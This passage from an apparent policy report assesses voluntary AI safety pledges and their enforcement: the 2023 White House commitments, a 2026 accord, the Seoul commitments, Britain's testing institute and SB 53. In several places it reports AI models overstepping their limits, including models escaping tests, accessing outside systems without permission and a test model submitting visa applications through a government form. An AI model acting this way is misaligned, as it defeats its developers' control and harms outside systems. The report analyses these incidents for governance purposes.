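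Frontier AI also has far fewer companies to compare. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 304 accidents across 23,780 plant-years (one plant observed for one year), and their result was still only marginally significant. Ten AI developers observed for ten years would provide 100 developer-years. If each developer had the same yearly risk of a serious accident as a chemical plant, about 1.3%, there would be more than a one in four chance of no accidents in that time. If pledges cut the risk by 69%, the chance would rise to about two in three. True catastrophes should be much rarer than chemical accidents, so a decade without one would be even weaker evidence that pledges work.

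There is also not much of a comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join a scheme at about the same time, which makes the scheme's effect hard to isolate. Most leading AI developers have likewise made some safety pledge, and those that refuse a particular pledge may differ from the others in many ways.

Assessors may therefore have to rely on precautions and less serious incidents, as outsiders do when they score how well AI developers keep their promises. But Responsible Care shows that it is risky to assume precautions work. Its members could have every required management system, and later a certificate to prove it, without cutting pollution any faster than their competitors. A score for AI developers would measure safety better if it gave credit for results that paperwork alone could not produce, such as a launch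 that the developer delayed after a bad test or a safeguard that independent attackers failed to break.

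## The White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026

American AI developers have twice made joint safety promises at the White House, to President Biden in 2023 and to President Trump in 2026. Researchers have scored sixteen companies on the 2023 promises, so there is more evidence about those promises than about most AI pledges. The 2026 promises are only a few months old, but they add an outside auditor.

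### The eight commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe what each company promised to do:

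1. test its models with internal and external red teams, which try to make a model misbehave, for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks;
2. share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards with other companies and governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model;
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
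5. help people identify AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks;
6. report publicly on its models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests;
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, and support education about AI.

The commitments on testing and security partly overlap with the EU's duties for systemic-risk models. But none of the eight commitments sets a limit on risk or requires a company to hold back a model that does badly in its tests.

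President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. It was separate from the companies' commitments, so revoking it did not undo them. But the Biden White House had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, and after it left office nobody had that job, because the commitments had not set up a monitoring body.

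### How sixteen companies scored

In a study published in 2025, Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if that material showed it had done what the indicator described. The two scorers agreed in 75.6% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

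On average, the companies earned 53.3% of the points (54% in the abstract). OpenAI did best with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, and the September 2023 signatories 44.6%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the earlier group's slightly longer time to publish evidence explains the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months. They suspect that the July companies' existing practices already suited the commitments.

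Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, separates high scorers from low ones even more sharply. Its six members had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 36.7%. As with Responsible Care, the companies that did well might have done the same without signing.

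The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and the best three (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) each met two of the three indicators. One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but that figure does not match the individual scores.

The companies scored highest on identifying AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2%, but that average is inflated because companies that made no such models automatically received full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%.

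Two other indicators are more relevant to severe risks. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red teams had covered every kind of risk in the commitments. They were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with the government.

### What a low score means

A company could score zero on a commitment it had kept, because the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, except under the sixth commitment. They also had good reasons to keep some of it secret, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. The eleven companies that scored zero on security published too little to prove they had kept that commitment, but some of them may have had excellent security.

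Some of the scoring also went beyond what the companies had promised. Each indicator quotes the commitments word for word, but they are often vague, so the researchers had to decide what would earn a point. For example, the companies committed "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse of their products. For the point, a company had to identify such a team and document that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection did, and OpenAI missed the point despite its high total.

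The security commitment is another example, because it covers proprietary and unreleased weights. Meta scored zero, although it had less to protect because it let anyone download the weights of its main models at the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some commitments suited some signatories poorly, including companies that mostly do not develop models.

The researchers could also score companies generously, because they gave credit for a relevant step even if the company did other things that worked against it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. High scores also depended on the companies' own accounts, which outsiders had not necessarily checked.

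The secrecy would still count against a government that offered these commitments as its regime. The CJEU accepted in Schrems I that companies could certify themselves, but only if there were effective ways to detect breaches. If specialists who search hundreds of documents cannot tell whether a company kept its promise, a foreign authority could not either. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define completion and require companies to report publicly on what they did, perhaps after six months. Companies could also state in these reports which practices they changed because of their pledges.

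### Five questions for the 2023 commitments

1. Scope: The July version covered generative models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models then on the market. If "current" means July 2023, the promise now covers almost every leading model. If it means the day a new model appears, a model slightly behind the leader escapes. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Neither version covers developers that never signed, such as xAI.
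2. Substance: The commitments deal with the right subjects, including weapons and cyberattacks, but specify no particular test and no unacceptable level of risk.
3. Legal force: No law required the commitments or makes companies keep them, though consumer protection law may apply to them as public statements.
4. Supervision and sanctions: Nobody has the task of checking, and the commitments provide no penalty.
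5. Permanence: The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. A company might now argue that the EU AI Act or California's SB 53 has ended its promise. It could also simply withdraw.

The commitments clearly fail a test of legal force. They do somewhat better on a test of outcomes, since Anthropic and OpenAI could point to a good deal of published work, but there is little evidence for most other signatories.

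### Voluntary testing by the government

The federal government can test models if developers let it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute that gave its staff direct access to their models to assess risks. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

Trump went further on 2 June 2026 by signing an executive order that, according to PPC Land, set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as an apparent reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all called it an important step. They could easily support it, because a developer that dislikes the review can decline to take part.

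Government testing could resolve the main objection to the 2023 commitments because officials would see evidence that companies do not publish, as British officials did when they tested Anthropic's Mythos model. But a foreign authority judging the American regime would also need to see the results, or at least know which models officials had tested and whether a bad result had ever delayed a release.

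The review is also easy to abolish. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, says the president eliminated Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". A later president could revoke the June order just as quickly. Developers could stop participating even sooner, since the order does not bind them.

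### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the same day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". All of the companies except xAI had made the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first to sign in 2023, did not sign the accord.

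The accord came after models had repeatedly escaped from tests. By then Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the accord, each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

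- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
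- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, oversees the controls and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord sets out a more serious plan for supervision than the 2023 commitments did. If a company's engineers overlook a fault, three further checks could catch it. However, the company pays for all three. Two are internal, and the third, an outside auditor, reports to the company's board. The accord does not appear to require anyone to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government, so an audit could make models safer without giving a foreign authority any evidence that it had.

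The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Until those exist, each company decides what its controls should achieve. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The accord also sets no deadline or penalty.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text says that turning the measures into law may make sense over time, and that the companies are committed to them either way.

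### Deadlines without an auditor

The companies agreed to a timetable at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. Each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for the internal controls by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

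A company can thus hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that there is still no penalty for missing a date and no deadline for finishing an audit, and that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. As of early December, no company appears to have named its auditor, and the signatories do not appear to have published a common standard.

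Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if auditors had to be accredited, but the question is reasonable. Independent auditors did not clearly improve Responsible Care, and an auditor who only confirms that an AI developer has controls could have as little effect.

Agreeing on a stricter common standard also carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring warns that the signatories' regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. A standard issued by a regulator would expose the companies to less of this risk than one they negotiated among themselves.

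### Official action since the accord

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson and two other senior officials lead it.

Within a week the force told AI companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour by their models. It was responding to incidents at Anthropic that *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised.

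The force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. That description alone does not create a legal duty, and the US government has not made clear which statute, if any, supports the demand. UA.News found no indication of how the government would monitor compliance or punish a company that failed to report. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, sets deadlines for such reports, and the underlying AI Act provides for fines.

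The Justice Department took a different approach on the day of the December meeting, issuing guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. Independent testing is one of the guidance's areas of emphasis, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). The guidance creates no new offence. But prosecutors already consider a company's compliance when they decide how to deal with misconduct, so a developer that ignored its auditor might fare worse if it later broke the law.

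### Could the FTC enforce these pledges?

Both sets of promises are public statements, so the FTC could try to enforce them under Section 5, but their wording would often make that difficult. The agency would struggle to prove that a company had failed to empower its safety team "generally". It would have a better case against a company that promised rewards for reporting vulnerabilities and never offered any, if it could show that the promise mattered to customers. That may be easier to show for a bank buying AI services than for someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday.

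The accord is easier to check in one respect, because a company either has an external auditor or does not. The FTC would have a strong case against a company that falsely told customers it had hired one. It would have a much weaker case against a company that missed a date it had said it would "aim" for.

Unlike academic researchers, the FTC can demand internal documents, which would show whether a company had broken its promise or kept it without saying so. In October 2026, it subpoenaed documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported the subpoenas, and the agency confirmed them. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents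 and consumer harms*. The FTC also planned to question senior executives under oath.

By mid-October the investigation had produced these demands but no public finding, lawsuit or order. It reportedly covers misleading claims about safety, so it could become the first real test of whether deception law applies to AI pledges. It also covers whether the companies took reasonable precautions. The FTC can pursue that under its separate power over unfair practices, which it has used against companies that failed to secure customers' data. A case on that ground would not depend on any pledge, so it would do little to show whether pledges are enforceable.

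Ferguson's position is awkward. He leads the agency that would enforce the accord, and he also helps lead the force that works with the signatories on the president's behalf. The president wants the signatories to police themselves and can now dismiss FTC commissioners. The subpoenas show that the agency is still willing to investigate large AI companies, but a foreign authority might doubt that it would punish one against the president's wishes.

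State attorneys general may be more independent enforcers, because the president cannot dismiss them. Eight sued OpenAI in October for allegedly breaking consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. States could bring similar cases over broken safety pledges, though vague promises would pose much the same difficulty.

### Five questions for the accord

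1. Scope: The accord is about companies that train and deploy frontier models, but only six have signed. It names cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to computer systems. The EU's code also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control more broadly.
2. Substance: Each company needs controls, people to check them and a board committee to oversee them. It sets its own minimum standards and can decide for itself when a model is too dangerous to release.
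3. Legal force: The accord creates no new legal requirements. The FTC or a state might act against a company that lied about its controls.
4. Supervision and sanctions: An external auditor checks each company, which is an improvement on 2023, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. The White House has met the signatories to set dates, and nothing in the accord punishes a company that misses them.
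5. Permanence: A signatory could withdraw without breaking any law. The present administration's interest may discourage that for now, but another president could ignore the accord. Congress could also make it permanent, and it is already considering a bill that contains many of the same measures.

The accord fails a legal-force test as clearly as the 2023 commitments do. Under FATF's criteria, the president's signature might count as approval by a public authority, but the accord has no sanctions, and a company that only "aims" to do something has not accepted a mandatory requirement.

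It is too early to apply an outcome test. The companies could strengthen their case considerably in 2027 by naming credible auditors, publishing the standards those auditors used and releasing at least a summary of their findings. The most persuasive evidence would be a case in which auditors found a serious fault and the company delayed a model it wanted to sell as a result.

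## The Seoul commitments and the United Kingdom

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to decide in advance how much risk was too much, and not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep within that limit. In principle, this establishes when a company should hold back a dangerous model, which neither set of White House promises does. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments together. Britain still has no statute on frontier AI, so it relies on pledges like these and on a public institute that tests models with the developers' consent.

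### What the companies promised in Seoul

The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with companies from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The full text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Each company undertook to:

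- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them, and explain how it chose those thresholds;
- describe the safeguards that would keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights;
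- set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not bring the risk back down;
- assign responsibility for all this within the company, with enough resources to do it;
- report publicly on its progress, and explain what part outsiders played in checking it.

The companies had to show how they had done this by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also reaffirmed a list of practices, such as red-teaming and rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, that closely follows the White House commitments of 2023.

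Under the Seoul commitments, companies' approaches "may evolve" as the science does, provided the companies explain the changes in public. They may also withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. In that case, they should share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home government, which the commitments define as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters.

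None of the signatories has its headquarters in Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google, an American company, signed the commitments. The British government helped broker the pledge but therefore gained no special right to information under it.

### Each company sets its own limit

When the commitments came out, Maria Koskinen of the AI governance company Saidot said that, unlike the EU AI Act, they let organisations determine their own thresholds for risk (*New global AI safety commitments echo EU's risk-based approach*, The Next Web, 2024). The EU's code of practice later gave developers similar freedom, but the Commission can still act against a developer whose limits are too lax, whereas nobody can overrule a lax threshold under the Seoul text.

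What the promise to hold back a dangerous model requires therefore depends on the threshold the company sets. The policies that METR quotes show how much thresholds can differ, even for the same risk. OpenAI asks whether a model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a dangerous scenario. OpenAI's baseline is fixed, but Meta's could move, because once a rival's model offers the same help, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the scenario.

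*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warns that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. If each developer may match the risk of the most dangerous model already on the market, a single careless release allows all the others to accept the same risk.

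A company can also change its thresholds. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues report that the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI had a good technical reason for the change.

Governments could have limited this problem by setting their own thresholds. In Seoul, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. When METR compared company policies in December 2025, each developer was still using its own thresholds.

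### Who published a framework

The deadline seems to have worked on the largest companies. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, wrote from the Paris summit that Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were releasing frameworks and that Google DeepMind had updated its own. So many first frameworks are unlikely to have appeared at once if the pledge had no influence. This is better evidence that a voluntary commitment changed what companies did than exists for most of the White House promises, although the change was in the companies' documents.

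Smaller and non-American signatories were less likely to publish the frameworks they had promised. An early 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven published frameworks, counting xAI's draft. Nvidia's brought the total to twelve by December, out of twenty signatories. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that had promised a framework and not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung are on neither list.

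According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework. Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires it to write a framework and show it to the AI Office if it makes a systemic-risk model. It may therefore have an unpublished framework that the AI Office can read.

### Four ways to grade a promise

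At least four groups have checked what the companies did about their Seoul commitments. Their results seem inconsistent because the groups examined different things.

| Assessment | What it examines | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, December 2025 | Which common elements the twelve published frameworks contain | No grades; nine have capability thresholds |
| Midas Project's Seoul tracker | Whether signatories did what the Seoul text asks | Anthropic B–, other leading developers C or worse |
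| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | How the frameworks compare with risk management in other dangerous industries | 8% to 34%, median 18% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Frameworks, testing, governance, research and openness at nine companies | C+ to F |

METR, which introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, recorded which elements each one included but did not score them. All twelve describe deployment safeguards, eleven describe security for model weights, and nine define capability thresholds. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

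The Seoul promise covers both development and deployment, but according to METR's lists, only six companies had conditions for halting both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By that count, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had written down their most important promise. METR checked only whether a company had a condition, so vague conditions counted as much as strict ones.

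The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, compared the frameworks with the Seoul text. Its February 2025 press release, republished by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), reported that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every component of the promise. This measure does not distinguish a company with one gap from a company that published nothing. The letter grades that CSIS cites are more informative, but they reflect the tracker's own judgement about how good a written policy is.

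Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI risk management, set a much stricter standard. They derived 65 criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion. They gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%. A framework that combined the highest-scoring passage from any company on each criterion would have scored 51%.

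These percentages do not mean that Anthropic kept about a third of its promises, because many of the criteria go beyond the Seoul text. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. A company also loses points for writing that it "may consider" a step instead of committing to it. The penalty is fair in a study of accountability, because nobody can later show that a company broke a promise to consider something. But it means that a careful developer whose lawyers prefer cautious wording would also score badly.

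The companies scored worst on matters that an outside judge would care about. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying what they meant. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks also left unclear who had the final say on stopping a model. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%, so there is a possible conflict of interest in that score.

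The broadest assessment comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Alibaba and Z.ai received a D–, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers had no fixed weights, so two of them could reasonably give different grades on the same evidence. Some indicators also have little to do with how safe a company's models are. Companies score better on one for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence.

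Meta's ranking depends on the method used. Stelling and colleagues gave it 21%, just ahead of Google DeepMind's 20%, because its framework makes firmer promises about modelling threats and monitoring models after release. The Future of Life Institute placed Meta well behind Google DeepMind, which does better on most of what companies do outside their frameworks. The wording of the frameworks would matter more to someone applying a legal-force test, and the companies' practice to someone applying an outcome test.

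Even the broadest of these assessments depends heavily on the companies' own accounts. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they scored the White House commitments. Anthropic comes first in all three graded assessments, which suggests that the top of the ranking is fairly robust. But a ranking only compares companies with one another, and a foreign authority has to decide whether an arrangement is good enough.

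### A model held back and a promise withdrawn

In early 2026, Anthropic provided the strongest evidence both for and against voluntary commitments. It withdrew a promise to pause in February, but in April it held back a model that it could have sold.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards for a model's capabilities. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

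Anthropic's reason was that if one developer stops while its competitors carry on, less careful companies will still produce the dangerous capability, and the developer that stopped will lose money, staff and influence over how the technology develops. Wildeford describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all developers would be better off if they were all careful, but each gains by cutting corners while the others do not.

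The argument is serious, and it is better for a company to say openly what it will do than to keep a promise on its website that it expects to break. Critics reply that a commitment to pause is only needed when pausing would set a company back. A company far ahead of its rivals loses little by delaying a model, but the new condition removes the promise in a close race, when a developer is most tempted to take risks. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute spoke of a "moving goalpost", and the institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

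The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases with conditions about competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place. This conclusion fits the United States and Britain better than the EU.

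Whether version 3.0 broke the Seoul commitments is debatable. The promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model has no exception for competition. But under the Seoul text, a company's approach to every paragraph may evolve, and Anthropic announced its change. The clearest breach would be if Anthropic judged that a model exceeded its thresholds and developed or deployed it anyway because a rival was close behind. Even then, no court or regulator would be responsible for deciding what the text meant.

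Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos Preview could discover and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and in April the company gave access only to a limited set of vetted organisations. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul pledge to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks. It adds that the outcome depended entirely on the developer's disposition, and that another company might have decided differently for commercial or strategic reasons.

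Anthropic deserves credit for the decision, since it gave up sales that its competitors would have wanted, but the decision is weaker evidence for the Seoul system. CSIS describes Mythos as having crossed a capability threshold that existing voluntary frameworks were not designed to anticipate, so Anthropic seems to have relied more on its judgement at the time than on a limit it had set beforehand. A foreign authority could not have predicted the decision from the company's framework, which Anthropic had just made less strict.

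CSIS says that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to withhold Mythos. In June, however, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not American citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. A government without an AI safety law can therefore still stop a release, at least for foreigners. But export controls are meant to keep technology from other countries, so they give a British official little assurance that American models are safe for British users.

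Anthropic has kept revising its framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions 3.1 and 3.2 in April, 3.3 in May and 3.4 after that. An authority that had accepted the framework as comparable at the start of the year would have had five new versions to assess. Some of the changes may be improvements, and frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast. But under a binding regime such as Singapore's for clearing houses, the regulator would have seen each change before it took effect and could have refused it.

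### Britain's testing institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, around the time of the summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and tries to defeat their safeguards. It is not a regulator and has no statutory powers over developers, so it cannot demand a model or a document, delay a release, or fine anyone. It gets access to a model before release only if the developer agrees.

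At the Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Computer Weekly asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The department answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

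Access later improved enough that the institute tested Mythos while the European Commission was still waiting to see it. Developers have reasons to cooperate with good testers. The institute may find a weakness before criminals do, and developers can tell their customers that they have submitted to a test by government experts. These reasons are strongest for a company that expects to do well on the test.

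British ministers have said for years that they would go further. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It has not yet brought in such a law, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

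There is a reasonable case for waiting to legislate. Wildeford points out that airlines adopted many safety practices voluntarily before governments made them law, and that a practice that has worked voluntarily is less likely to fail as a legal duty. He also doubts that frontier AI allows enough time for this, because capabilities advance within a few years and a single failure could be catastrophic. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but told reporters that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them (Tech Monitor, 2024). More than two years later, Britain has the commitments and the testing institute but has not passed the law.

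### The British arrangement under the five questions

1. Scope: The Seoul commitments cover the most capable general-purpose models of the companies that signed. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign. The institute can test any model it can obtain, including those that anyone may download, but it needs the developer's help to examine an unreleased one. Each developer largely decides which severe risks to cover.
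2. Substance: Companies should set thresholds, apply safeguards and withhold a model that remains too dangerous. This is more than either White House pledge asks. But there is no common threshold, and only some of the published frameworks contain conditions for stopping.
3. Legal force: The commitments have none of their own. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, so a false claim about safety could be expensive. Courts may also look at what careful companies normally do when they decide whether a developer was negligent. Wildeford notes that a widely kept voluntary commitment can raise that standard, though a negligence claim usually comes after somebody has suffered harm.
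4. Supervision and sanctions: The institute provides expert checks by people whom the developer does not employ, which neither White House pledge guarantees. It has no penalty to impose if a developer refuses a test or ignores the result.
5. Permanence: A company can revise its framework or stop cooperating. Ministers can change the institute's priorities or close it without asking Parliament to repeal anything. The American government could also restrict British access to American models, as its June directive showed.

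### Can public testing replace legal duties?

The British arrangement fails a legal-force test for the same reason as the White House accord. It has a better claim under an outcome test because it can produce evidence that does not come from the developer, which is the hardest thing for any voluntary regime to do. If the institute tests a model, finds a way round its safeguards and confirms that the developer has fixed the problem, a foreign authority has independent evidence to assess.

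To earn a good effectiveness rating under FATF's approach, Britain would also need to publish examples of developers that delayed or changed a model because of the institute's findings. The examples would have to be detailed enough for an outsider to see what the developer would otherwise have done.

The main weakness is that developers choose whether to take part. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer that has always let a public institute test its models, builds a model that helps novices make a pathogen. Larch is competing closely with other developers and suspects that the model will fail the institute's test. It can refuse the test, or hand the model over three days before launch, too late for the institute to test it properly. The institute's record would still look excellent, because it would cover only the models Larch was happy to submit. An assessor would also need to know about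 any refusals and how much time and access the testers had.

A bad result also has no automatic effect. The institute can warn the developer and advise ministers, and ministers can complain in public. This may well be enough if the company cares about its reputation or the fault is easy to fix. It is least likely to be enough when a fix would take months and a rival is about to launch. British testing therefore provides much of the detection that the CJEU required in Schrems I, but it does not provide the punishment that the court also required.

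A model that passes a good test before release is safer than an untested one, but it may still be dangerous, because such testing misses some dangers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in 2026 while the companies were still evaluating them, before there was any release for an institute to approve. Other problems appear only after release, when millions of people use a model in ways the testers did not think of. CSIS cites its researcher Aalok Mehta, who argues that even a licensing or pre-testing regime also needs monitoring, incident response and enforcement. CSIS also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which warns that sophisticated attackers can often get past current safeguards.

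Unlike Britain, the EU has strong legal duties, but it has only a small unit to evaluate models. Britain's evaluation team is harder to create than legal duties are, since Parliament can pass a law in a few months but assembling a team that frontier developers respect takes years.

For that reason, Britain could improve its position with a fairly short act. The act would require developers to give the institute timely access to their most capable models, whether or not they planned to release them, and to report serious incidents. It would also let a regulator delay a release while a serious fault remained. The institute might not want that last power, because engineers may speak less freely to testers who can block their product, so the government could give it to a separate body. Day-to-day testing would hardly change, but Larch could no longer avoid testing when it had something to hide.

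## California's SB 53 and the laws of New York and Illinois

California has passed a frontier AI law, as British ministers have promised to do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025, and developers have had to comply with it since January 2026. The act gives no public body the power to test a model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and SB 315 in Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Any American claim to a comparable regime with legal force depends heavily on these three laws.

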